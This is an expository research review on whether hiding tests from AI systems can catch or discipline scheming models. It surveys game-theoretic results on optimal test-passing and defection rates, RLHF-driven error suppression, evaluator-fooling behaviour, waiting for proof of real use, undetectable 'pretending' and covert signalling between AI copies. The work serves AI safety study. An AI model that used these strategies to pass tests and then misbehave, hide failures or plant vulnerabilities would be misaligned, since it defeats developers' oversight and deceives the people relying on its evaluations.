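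A scheming AI has to decide to behave well for now, and later decide when to stop. A rough picture of the world is enough for the first decision. For the second, it needs some sign that training is over or that nobody can correct it any more. Krueger's claim that an AI must know exactly where and when it is fits the second decision much better than the first. If developers hide the AI's location, it may wait indefinitely for that sign.

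Whether that AI is deceiving anyone depends on the definition. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, compares two AI gardeners whose owners want native plants in a natural style. One misunderstands what its owner finds beautiful and proudly shows off imported tulips in hexagons. The other understands perfectly well but would rather grow grass, which is less work, so it plants native flowers only while somebody is watching. Let A be the AI's goal, B its behaviour and O whether it is under observation (1 if so, 0 if not), and let I measure how much one variable reveals about another. For Young, deceptive alignment implies that

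I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0)

which means that behaviour reveals much less about the goal under observation than it does otherwise. An AI that gets no clue about whether anyone is watching cannot vary its behaviour accordingly. As long as its goals do not vary with observation either, the two quantities are equal, and it cannot be deceptively aligned in Young's sense.

Under Ward's definition, the same AI may still be a deceiver. If it reports every password only so that the developer will not shut it down, the developer still wrongly believes that it is harmless. The claim that ignorance will prevent deception could therefore mean either that the AI will not act on its bad goals or that its developers will not be mistaken about them. For an AI that is unsure whether it is being tested and always behaves safely, the claim is true only in the first sense.

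### Misleading without knowing

A system can also mislead people without having worked out that doing so helps it, because a selection process keeps whichever variants happen to mislead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how this happened with the digital organisms that stopped their unwanted behaviour during tests. Charles Ofria was studying how small self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

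The copying rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Mutants that stopped survived, and their descendants inherited the behavior. Nothing in the account suggests that an organism represented the test or the experimenter.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, which in effect hid the test from the organisms. This helped, but they kept getting faster. They now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have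 copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Hiding the test had some effect even on programs that had no concept of a test, because their halting depended on a particular input. It did not affect random behaviour that needed no input. Kovařík and colleagues mention an example from agriculture, *Vavilovian mimicry*, in which weeds came to look like crops, without any knowledge of weeding, because people pulled up the ones that looked different.

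A simulated robot hand misled its evaluators without needing to recognise a test or behave differently when unobserved. Its developers trained it to grasp an object by asking people which of its movements looked better. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes how the hand instead learned to hover in front of the object, where the camera's angle made this look like a successful grasp. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which gave the evaluators more information without taking any away from the hand.

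*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and training steers the AI towards what they prefer. In the paper's model, the AI sees the whole situation, but the evaluators see only part of it, such as a log file, and judge the rest by what they believe probably happened. The paper proves that, under these conditions and with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest apparent value, J<sub>obs</sub>, over the one with the highest true value, J.

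One of their examples is an AI that installs software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. With made-up numbers, a working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and the log shows each success. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the evaluators think there is a 20% chance that the AI hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so they value that outcome at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

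| What the AI does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 3 | 3 |
| Installs with errors suppressed | 2 | 4.4 |
| Does not try | 0 | −1.2 |

Normal logging is the best policy, but RLHF teaches the AI to suppress errors. The AI would stop only if the evaluators thought that more than two thirds of silent logs meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues define two ways such a policy can go wrong. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which evaluators overrate a policy's results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate them. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another, if both E⁺ and J<sub>obs</sub> are higher. It shows overjustification, relative to another, if both E⁻ and J are lower. An overjustifying AI gives up real value to keep people from underrating it, for example by filling the log with unwanted details to prove that it did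 the work.

Their main theorem assumes that the same situation always produces the same observation. Take a policy π<sub>obs</sub> that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and a policy π* that is best by true value but not by apparent value. Then π<sub>obs</sub> must show deceptive inflation or overjustification relative to π*, or both. The reason is short. For any policy, J<sub>obs</sub> − J = E⁺ − E⁻. Since π<sub>obs</sub> has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than π*,

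E⁺(π<sub>obs</sub>) − E⁻(π<sub>obs</sub>) > E⁺(π*) − E⁻(π*)

and this is possible only if people overrate π<sub>obs</sub> more than π*, or underrate it less.

The theorem depends on the evaluators' ignorance and does not refer to what the AI knows about them. Lang and colleagues point out that if the evaluators knew the AI's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal, even if the evaluators observed nothing. The theorem describes the policies that RLHF would favour with unlimited data, but does not show how often real training reaches them. In two toy experiments, though, agents switched between honest and misleading behaviour at or close to the predicted thresholds.

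Arguably, a robot hand or a software installer of this kind is not deceiving anyone. Lang and colleagues distinguish their result from deceptive alignment and from definitions that require intention. It is unclear whether either system meets Ward's definition, which applies to agents, meaning systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A finished robot hand would not adapt to a second camera, but training with a second camera would probably have produced a different hand. Whether the hand intends to mislead therefore depends on whether its training counts as part of the agent. If it does, an agent can deceive without knowing anything about its overseers. Either way, the evaluators are wrong about what the hand is doing.

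### Which deception ignorance could prevent

Withholding information from an AI can remove only behaviour that depends on that information. Scheming clearly does, because a schemer must work out that pretending is worthwhile and recognise when to stop. Withholding information could in principle interfere with both. The signs an AI would use to recognise when to stop look like the better target, because it needs very little general knowledge to conclude that pretending is worthwhile.

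Even temporary ignorance may help. Carlsmith observes that before a model understands its situation, training penalises schemer-like goals whenever they lead it to sacrifice reward, because the model does not yet know to hide them. If developers could delay that understanding, they would have more time to find and correct such goals. Carlsmith thinks avoiding situational awareness is worth exploring for tasks such as coding, where a model may not need it, but he does not want to rely on this approach.

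Selection can also produce misleading behaviour that depends on a cue, such as the halting of the first digital organisms. Removing the cue stops that behaviour, whether or not the system knows what the cue means.

Keeping an AI ignorant cannot prevent deception that consists of doing the same thing every time. An AI that installs software can suppress errors every time without knowing that anyone reads the log, that it is in training, or even whether the last installation failed. RLHF will favour this policy for as long as the evaluators overrate the results. To prevent this, the developers would have to show the evaluators the missing error messages or make them more suspicious of logs that show no errors.

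## Hiding whether a task is a test

If a scheming AI cannot tell when testing is over, any misbehaviour it would risk in real use may also show up in a test. Chen and colleagues modelled this idea as a game and proved several results about it. Their results are the closest so far to the rigorous work Krueger asked for.

### The game

The players are a developer and an AI, which economists would call the principal and the agent. The AI is misaligned with probability π and otherwise aligned. It knows which it is, but the developer does not. Every task offers the same two actions, one good and one bad. In the server example, the AI can report the password it has found or use it to escape. Only what it does in real use affects anyone's payoff:

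| | AI reports the password in real use | AI uses the password in real use | Developer does not deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | G | −1 | 0 |
| Aligned AI | G | −1 | 0 |
| Misaligned AI | −1 | R | 0 |

Payoffs are scaled separately for the developer and the misaligned AI, so that each one's loss is 1. The developer gains G from good behaviour and loses from bad behaviour. The misaligned AI gains R from bad behaviour and loses from good behaviour, so it would rather stay out of use than do honest work. Chen and colleagues chose this as a worst case.

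The developer cannot punish the AI, take away its options or read its goals. It can only test the AI and decide whether to deploy it:

1. The developer chooses a number of tests, N, and a rule for which results lead to deployment.
2. The AI learns whether it is aligned.
3. The AI takes the N tests.
4. The developer applies the rule.
5. If the developer deploys the AI, it performs one real task.

The AI knows N and the rule, but the tests and the real task all lie in a single information set, meaning it cannot tell them apart. It can choose only a probability p of reporting the password, which applies separately to every task. Chen and colleagues assume that the AI follows the plan it would have chosen before the game began. Whether it would still endorse that plan partway through is a separate puzzle.

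### How a misaligned AI replies

Suppose that a single failure bars the AI from deployment. An aligned AI always reports the password. A misaligned AI that always uses the password never reaches the real server and gets 0. If it always reports the password, it reaches the real server but behaves well there too, and gets −1. It does better by randomising, which gives it an expected payoff of

V(p) = p<sup>N</sup> × [(1 − p)R − p]

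Here p<sup>N</sup> is the chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what the AI expects from real use. Setting the derivative to zero gives N[R − (R + 1)p] = (R + 1)p, so the best reply is

p* = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

The table shows the results for an AI that values escape as much as it dislikes honest work (R = 1) and for one that values escape nine times as much (R = 9).

| Number of tests | Good behaviour per task, R = 1 | Passes every test, R = 1 | Good behaviour per task, R = 9 | Passes every test, R = 9 |
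|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |

Adding tests makes the AI behave better, because any given task is more likely to be a test, but the AI also has to behave well more times in a row to pass. Chen and colleagues prove that every extra test lowers a misaligned AI's chance of passing, whatever the value of R. How fast the chance falls depends on R. When R = 9, it takes 35 tests to bring it below 1%.

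The chance of passing has two factors:

[N/(N + 1)]<sup>N</sup> × [R/(R + 1)]<sup>N</sup>

The left-hand factor starts at 1/2 and never falls below 1/e, or about 37%. Any other change in the product comes from the right-hand factor, which reflects the AI's dislike of honest work in real use.

Testing therefore reveals misaligned AIs, which Chen and colleagues call the screening effect, and makes those that get through behave better in real use, which they call the disciplining effect. After ten tests with R = 1, a misaligned AI that reaches the real server still reports the password 45% of the time, but it would never do so if it could recognise the real server.

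### Whether to catch misaligned AIs or use them

A developer might want to deploy an AI that it knows is misaligned, if the AI behaves well often enough. The developer gains only if the AI behaves well with a probability above 1/(G + 1). The AI would rather not be deployed than behave well with a probability above R/(R + 1). Both can gain only if the first limit is below the second, which requires RG > 1.

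If R ≤ 1/G, no rate of good behaviour is both profitable for the developer and acceptable to a misaligned AI. The developer can then do no better than to reject every misaligned AI, for an expected payoff of (1 − π)G. With R = 1 and G = 0.5, for example, the developer needs good behaviour more than 67% of the time, but the AI will accept at most 50%. With the same R and G = 3, the developer needs only 25%, so it could profit from a misaligned AI if it kept the AI under enough pressure.

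For the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, G is probably tiny. If an escape would harm the developer a thousand times as much as honest work benefits it, G is 0.001. The developer then needs good behaviour 99.9% of the time, and should try to benefit from misaligned AIs only if R is above 1,000. In most such cases, hiding tests is useful for catching misaligned AIs.

### Whether the developer has to bind itself

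These effects could depend on whether the developer can commit to a rule in advance. Proposition 1 assumes it can. Under that assumption, the developer gets as close as it likes to its best possible payoff by running more tests. When R ≤ 1/G, it uses the strict rule, deploying only after a perfect record.

When R > 1/G, the developer uses a more lenient rule. With R = 1 and G = 3, it might run a very large number of tests and deploy any AI that reports the password in at least 49% of them. A misaligned AI will aim just above 49%, since a lower rate would almost certainly get it rejected and a higher one would give up escapes for almost no extra chance of deployment. As the number of tests grows, the developer can move the threshold towards 50%. If 40% of AIs are misaligned, the developer's expected payoff approaches 2.2, compared with 1.8 if it could identify and reject all of them. The misaligned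 AI deceives nobody here, since the developer deploys it even though it fails about half its tests.

In Proposition 2, the developer cannot commit to a rule in advance, so a rule works only if the developer will still want to follow it after seeing the results. The strict rule meets this condition when R ≤ 1/G. After one failure, the developer knows that the AI is misaligned and expects to lose by deploying it. After a perfect record in enough tests, the developer is confident that the AI is aligned. Screening therefore still becomes perfect as the number of tests grows.

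The lenient rule fails because the developer would gain by breaking it. Suppose an AI reports the password in only 40% of the tests. The developer has threatened to reject such an AI, but would gain by deploying any AI that behaves well more than 25% of the time. The AI foresees this and behaves worse. Its good behaviour settles at exactly 25%, where the developer gains nothing from deploying an AI that it knows to be misaligned. With these numbers, a single test under the strict rule is enough to produce this result, and the developer's payoff is 1.8. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment the payoff can never exceed (1 − π)G.

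### A random number of tests

The developer could also keep the AI unsure whether a task is a test without erasing its memory. The AI would remember every earlier task, but the developer would draw the number of tests at random, so the AI would never know whether the current task is the real one. Proposition 4 shows that a developer who can commit in advance can again get arbitrarily close to its best payoff.

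To catch misaligned AIs, the developer might draw a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, and deploy the AI after that many tests if its record is perfect. A misaligned AI uses the password in the first task, because waiting would not make any later task more likely to be the real one and might mean doing honest work on the real server. The developer catches it unless the number drawn is 0, which happens 1% of the time. To make misaligned AIs behave well instead, the developer makes higher numbers more likely. With R = 1, each number can be twice as likely as the one before. A misaligned AI then behaves well until the last possible task, which it reaches about half the time, and misbehaves there.

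Both schemes require the developer to make unattractive promises. It must sometimes deploy an AI it has never tested, or deploy one at a point where it knows a misaligned AI will misbehave. Chen and colleagues think a developer would be much less likely to keep these promises than the ones it makes to an AI without memory.

Proposition 5 states that if the developer cannot bind itself and the AI remembers its tests, testing is worthless. The developer's payoff is then at most

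max{0, (1 − π)G − π}

which it could get by ignoring tests and either deploying the AI or not. The argument works backwards from the last possible task. An AI that has already taken the maximum number of tests knows that the next task is real, and a misaligned one will misbehave. A developer at that point will deploy only if it is confident enough that the AI is aligned. Chen and colleagues hold that a perfect record cannot make it any more confident than it was at the start.

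This last step appears to be mistaken. A misaligned AI may randomise in earlier tasks, and a good result is then evidence that the AI is aligned. Take R = 1, G = 0.5, π = 0.4 and a limit of one test, for which the proposition gives a maximum payoff of 0. Suppose the two sides act as follows:

- The developer deploys the AI untested with probability 1/3. Otherwise, it runs one test and deploys the AI if it passes.
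- A misaligned AI reports the password in its first task with probability 0.4, and never in its second.

In its first task, the misaligned AI has the same expected payoff from reporting the password (−1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3) as from using it (1/3 + 0 = 1/3). The developer has the same expected payoff from deploying at once (0.3 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6) = 0.14) as from testing first (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14). Neither has a reason to change its odds, so their strategies form an equilibrium without commitment, and its value is higher than the supposed maximum. With a limit of two tests, there is an equilibrium worth about 0.22.

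Testing can therefore help even when the AI remembers and the developer cannot bind itself. Erasing the AI's memory is still better for the developer. With one test and no memory, the developer gets about 0.24 using the same numbers.

### Paying to simulate an AI

This model assumes that tests cost nothing, but *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) had already studied a game in which they have a cost. Alice is considering letting an AI made by a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, which is her savings plus the profit. Alice expects it to defect, so she declines.

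Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, Bobble's AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The AI has to defect sometimes, because if it never did, Alice would have no reason to pay for the simulation. If the simulation cost $1,000, the AI would defect 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both sides.

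The simulation in this game reveals exactly what the AI will do, including the result of any coin it tosses. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), lets the simulation reveal only the probability of each action. Alice now gains 20 if the AI cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. The AI's maker can lower its rate of cooperation to about 83%, where Alice just breaks even by trusting it. She then has nothing to gain by paying for a simulation, so she walks away again. The break-even rate is 1/(G + 1) with G = 0.2, and a misaligned AI's rate of good behaviour falls to the same point in Chen and colleagues' model when the developer cannot commit itself.

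The arrangement can work if the AI is ignorant of something else, namely how much Alice trusts it. Suppose she can also trust it partially, with less to gain and less to lose. To earn her full trust, the AI now has to cooperate about 88% of the time. Alice then gains from full trust, and if simulation takes few enough resources, both she and the AI are better off.

### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

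Chen and colleagues' AI performs one real task, whereas a commercial system performs millions. In their 2025 paper on AI testing, Kovařík and colleagues analyze an example in which a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. In each task, the assistant either complies by writing secure code or defects by planting a vulnerability. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and the company deploys it only if the tests reveal no planted vulnerabilities.

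Suppose an assistant is given 1,000 tests and 10,000 real tasks. If it is misaligned and defects in a fixed 1% of tasks, its chance of passing every test is less than 1 in 20,000. A simple safety argument might rely on a fixed rate like this, but an assistant that recognised the tests would comply in all of them and then defect in all 10,000 real tasks. If it cannot recognise them, it has to choose a single rate of defection for all 11,000 tasks.

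Let each defect in real use be worth 1 to the misaligned assistant, let each act of compliance in real use be worth u, and let it get 0 if the company doesn't deploy it. Its best rate of compliance is

N/(N + 1) × 1/(1 − u)

or 100% if this comes to more than 1. It is the same formula as before, with u = −1/R. Kovařík and colleagues take the case u = 0, in which the assistant doesn't mind complying but gains nothing from it. It defects about once in 1,000 tasks. It has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and if it does, it plants about ten vulnerabilities. A perfect record lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to only 27%.

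Chen and colleagues proved that enough tests catch almost every misaligned AI, but in this example no number of tests will. Honest work in real use has negative utility for their AI, so it behaves well at most R/(R + 1) of the time, and a long series of tests catches it. Here u = 0, so that limit does not apply. If the company runs ten times as many tests, the assistant defects a tenth as often, and its chance of passing stays at 37%. The extra tests do reduce the harm, since the expected number of vulnerabilities after deployment is the number of uses divided by N + 1.

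A small change in u makes a large difference:

| Value of complying in real use, u | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Practically zero | About 5,000 |
| −0.01 | 0.002% | About 109 |
| −0.001 | 14% | About 20 |
| 0 | 37% | About 10 |
| 0.001 or more | 100% | 0 |

Enough tests will catch the assistant if u is negative, while if u is positive, at least 1/u − 1 tests will make it comply every time. Chen and colleagues find the same in their own model when they let the misaligned AI prefer honest work to not being used. A single test then makes the AI behave perfectly if misbehaviour is worth at most twice as much to it as honest work. The company never finds out that such an AI is misaligned, and the good behaviour lasts only as long as the AI thinks it might be in a test.

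Nobody knows whether u would be positive or negative for a real misaligned AI. An AI that hoped to gain influence through deployment might value even honest work, while one that thought its work was helping a rival's plans might prefer not to be deployed. A developer who plans to rely on one of the two effects is therefore guessing at the AI's goals.

The example also assumes that the assistant values every vulnerability equally. Suppose that it wants to plant just one, and that further ones are worth nothing to it. Let y be its chance of passing all the tests, and k the number of uses divided by the number of tests. Its chance of passing and then planting at least one vulnerability is

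y(1 − y<sup>k</sup>)

With k = 10, as here, the assistant does best by defecting about once in 4,200 tasks. It passes the tests 79% of the time and then succeeds 91% of the time, for an overall success rate of 72%. That rate would be 25% if the company ran as many tests as uses, and about 3.5% if it ran ten tests for every use. When a single misdeed is enough, as with an escape, even a very large number of tests gives little protection if the system will perform many more real tasks.

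Because real systems also perform many kinds of task, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* extends the testing game to several scenarios and several rounds of real use. An AI might then behave perfectly in one scenario so that it can misbehave in another. Finding the AI's best strategy in such games is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In the paper's experiments, an exact solver failed on simulation games with more than about 100,000 decision points. Faster methods, which guarantee only that no small change would improve the strategy, handled games with millions of decision points. They also matched the exact optimum in the simulation games for which the paper reports one. The difficulty affects the AI too, since the theorems assume that it works out its best reply.

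### What the results assume

The central assumption is that tests and real tasks look identical to the AI. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, argue that this is possible in principle because an AI receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a simulation could reproduce exactly. They are confident that this works in practice for a program that reads a few numbers and outputs the size of a donation. If the program had to donate through its owner's online bank account, the simulation would need a convincing copy of the bank. They expect the difficulty to rise sharply the more an AI needs to interact with the real world.

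*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that if an AI's inputs carry any information about whether it is being tested, a capable AI can in principle act on that information, and running more tests of the same kind does not change this. However, Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works when the clues are noisy, provided that every clue can also appear in tests.

The AI must also not remember its tests. This is easier with software than with people, because a developer can run many copies of an AI side by side or reset it to the same state after each task. However, Kovařík and colleagues note that current models are trained on a large part of the internet and so may recognise published tests. Chen and colleagues also object that running an AI repeatedly with altered memories might wrong it if it has interests of its own.

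The AI must also care only about what happens in real use, so the only consequence of failing a test that matters to it is being kept out of use. Chen and colleagues mention that this condition could fail if a misaligned AI expects the developer to replace it with another AI that has similar goals, because it would then lose less by being rejected and have less reason to behave. The AI might instead expect the developer to retrain it and change its goals, in which case it would lose more by being rejected and try harder to pass.

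Finally, the developer has to be able to recognise misbehaviour. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action to the coding example, called pretending, which advances the assistant's goals as far as possible without any risk of detection. A misaligned assistant then never complies, because pretending looks the same to the developer and is worth more to the assistant. If pretending is worth 0.2 per task, the assistant will pretend every time, pass all 1,000 tests and gain 2,000 from its 10,000 uses. More tests will not change this, because they only give the assistant a reason to choose misbehaviour that the developer cannot detect.

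Tests can also reject an aligned assistant for honest mistakes. An assistant that accidentally writes insecure code in 1% of tasks has a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. To deploy it, the company would have to tolerate some failures, and a misaligned assistant could then write insecure code on purpose up to the same limit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their scheme suits tasks that a developer can simulate, that matter only when done for real, and that are easy to check. Their example of work that is easy to check is writing a correct proof of an important conjecture. They suspect that more valuable work, such as carrying out long-term plans, is often harder to simulate and to check.

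Economists have also looked for protection that doesn't depend on hiding tests. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how much information and discretion a developer should allow an AI that may be hostile, to limit the damage. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a developer who commits in advance to rewards or permissions that depend on what an AI reveals about itself. In their model, an AI can hide abilities in an evaluation but cannot fake them. In one of their examples, where more capable AIs are also better aligned, the developer can do as well as if it knew the AI's abilities and goals. If more capable AIs are worse aligned, the developer gains nothing by asking the AI to reveal itself and does best by giving every AI the same permissions.

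## Partial clues and reasoning about one's own location

Chen and colleagues' main results assume that the AI gets no clues about where it is, such as more irregular traffic on real servers. In a further result, they let it see clues. Whether testing still works then depends more on whether those clues also appear in tests than on their accuracy.

### Clues that also appear in tests

In this version of the game, the AI sees one of finitely many signals before each task and can report the password with a different probability after each one. A signal may be accurate or nearly worthless, and it may depend on earlier signals and the AI's earlier actions. Chen and colleagues explain that signals could help a misaligned AI behave better when a task looks like a test than when it looks real. If the signals in one test are related to those in the next, they could also help the AI partly infer its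 past choices and coordinate with them.

Proposition 3 requires the signals to have "full support in testing", meaning that every signal on the list has a probability above some fixed ε > 0 in every test, whatever happened earlier and however many tests the developer runs. If this condition holds and the developer commits to deploying the AI only after a perfect record, the developer's chance of catching a misaligned AI approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

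The proof is short. A misaligned AI, which gains R from an escape and loses 1 from honest work, would do better to fail the tests than to report the password with a probability above R/(R + 1) after every signal. So there must be at least one signal after which it uses the password with a probability of at least 1/(R + 1). That signal keeps appearing in tests, and sooner or later the AI uses the password in one of them. The same reasoning gives an explicit limit:

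chance of passing N tests ≤ [1 − ε/(R + 1)]<sup>N</sup>

With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, 919 tests are enough to bring the chance below 1%. With ε = 0.001, it takes about 9,200.

Chen and colleagues work out the AI's best reply when there are only two signals, "looks like a test" and "looks real". The table applies their formulas to an AI with R = 1, assuming 90% of real tasks look real.

| Share of tests that look real | Passes 100 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
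|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.12% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |

Without any clues, the same AI has a 0.04% chance of passing ten tests. With clues, it reports the password whenever a scene looks like a test, so the developer learns only from tests that look real. A developer whose tests rarely look real may therefore learn more by making some of them more realistic than by adding more of the same kind.

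### Proof of real use

The guarantee can disappear if some clue never occurs in tests. Chen and colleagues study this with "truth-or-nothing" signals, where the AI either sees proof of where it is or sees nothing informative. Let p be the share of tests that contain proof of being a test, and q the share of real tasks that contain proof of being real. A misaligned AI reports the password when it has proof of a test and uses it when it has proof of real use. When it has no proof, its best probability of reporting is

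N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1) × 1/(1 − q) − 1/(N + 1) × p/(1 − p)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range.

With many tests, the result depends on whether q is above or below 1/(R + 1). An AI that misbehaves only when it has proof of real use expects a payoff of qR − (1 − q) from deployment. If q is above 1/(R + 1), this payoff is positive, so the AI can behave perfectly until the proof arrives. If q is below that threshold, the payoff is negative, so the AI sometimes misbehaves without proof, and enough tests will catch it. An AI that values escape more will wait for rarer proof, since the threshold is 50% for R = 1, 10% for R = 9 and 1% for R = 99.

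Suppose that R = 9, that 20% of real tasks contain proof, and that tests never give themselves away:

| Number of tests | Reports the password without proof | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 100% |

More tests make this AI harder to catch, but they also improve its behaviour in real use until it misbehaves only in the 20% of real tasks where it has proof that the task is real. After the eighth test, further tests reveal nothing and don't change its behaviour.

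Kovařík and colleagues call this waiting for a "green flag". They also describe waiting for a "yellow flag", which makes sense when the AI can often recognize tests but can rarely confirm that a task is real. A scene without proof either way is then the best opportunity the AI can expect, so it uses the password there. Testing can catch this AI because some tests also lack proof.

The truth-or-nothing model is consistent with Proposition 3. Proof of real use has zero probability in tests, so the proposition's full-support condition fails. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, since screening also works without it when q is below 1/(R + 1). Proof of being in a test does not violate the condition, as long as the other signals also appear in tests. A developer should therefore worry more about signs that only the real world can produce, such as the stock market's human-like reaction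 in Nate Soares's example.

An AI in long use may eventually see proof that a task is real, even if such proof is rare. If one real task in 1,000 contains it, an AI that performs 10,000 real tasks has a 99.995% chance of seeing it at least once. The AI loses nothing by waiting for this proof if it doesn't mind working honestly in the meantime.

### What a clean record can tell an evaluator

A similar limit holds for systems that do not plan. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then used in snow. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain some feature, such as snow, and δ the share of real inputs that contain it. Let L be the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the feature, where loss runs from 0 to 1. An evaluator draws m test inputs at random, sees only the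 system's outputs, and estimates the system's average loss in real use.

Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the feature is present. Whatever method the evaluator uses, its expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

The last factor is the chance that none of the m inputs contains the feature. In that case, the evaluator sees the same results from both models and has to give the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by at least δL. (This simple argument would even support a bound twice as large.)

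Suppose that the feature appears in one test in 1,000 and in half of all real tasks, and that the unsafe model fails exactly when the feature appears. The true failure rate is then 0% for the safe model and 50% for the unsafe one. After 166 tests, no method can guarantee an average error below about 10.6 percentage points. The evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the feature at least once.

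If the feature never appears in tests, the bound stays at δL/4 however many tests the evaluator runs. An AI that waits for proof of real use fits this case, except that it picks the feature itself. Srivastava's theorem covers the worst case, so it does not imply that models usually behave this way. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot choose the test inputs. A developer who knew which feature mattered could put it in every test, but an AI looking for signs of real use may pick one that nobody has thought of.

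### Why counting bits is not enough

A developer who cannot remove every clue might instead limit the total amount of information the AI gets about its location. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such limits. It starts from a problem the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer lets a program process confidential data, and the program has to send its owner a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. If the customer cannot close this channel, the classical advice is to reduce the number of bits it can carry.

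Schroeder de Witt argues that this advice limits harm only under further assumptions. A program that leaks at random will probably waste a single bit on something trivial. A strategic program can use the bit for the most damaging fact in the record, such as whether somebody has a particular diagnosis, provided that it and the owner can both work out which fact that is. A limit on leaked information therefore supports a limit on harm only if at least one of three things is true:

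- The sender is not strategic.
- The two parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel carries too little information to convey even the most harmful fact.

The note offers a conceptual argument, not a new theorem, and it concerns leaks from an AI, whereas hidden tests keep information from one. But the testing game shows the same gap between bits and harm. Take an AI with R = 9 that faces 999 tests and one real task, and compare two clues:

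- The scene looks real in 90% of real tasks and in 10% of tests. On average, this tells the AI about 0.0025 bits per task about where it is. Its chance of passing every test is about 1 in 190,000.
- Proof of real use appears in 20% of real tasks and never in tests. This tells the AI only about 0.0020 bits per task, but it passes every test and then misbehaves in a fifth of real tasks.

The second clue conveys less information but defeats the tests completely, because all its information comes when the AI can use it.

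Copies of an AI that can leave each other messages are closer to Schroeder de Witt's setting. Erasing the AI's memory may achieve little if a tested copy can leave one mark on the server and later copies can guess what it means because they think alike.

### How an AI judges where it is

All these results assume that the AI follows the plan it would have made before the first task. In practice, an AI chooses in the middle of a task, with some belief about where it is. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) uses the example of an absent-minded driver to show that such an agent may want to abandon its best plan.

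A man in a bar is planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. The second exit leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and he will not remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

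4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He then reaches an exit and thinks again. Every trip passes the first exit, and two thirds of trips reach the second, so he gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose that he now picks a new probability p and expects to use it at any later exit too. His expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × [p + 4(1 − p)]

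This is highest at p = 1/3. He has learned nothing unexpected, and his preferences are the same, but he wants to change his plan.

The conflict depends on how he forms his belief and on what he thinks his choice affects. Philosophers have two standard rules for the belief:

- The self-indication assumption (SIA) counts arrivals at exits. Over many trips, 60% of arrivals are at the first exit, so he gives that exit a probability of 60%.
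- The self-sampling assumption (SSA) starts from whole trips and divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches. A third of trips end at the first exit, and the other two thirds reach both, so the first exit gets 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 67%.

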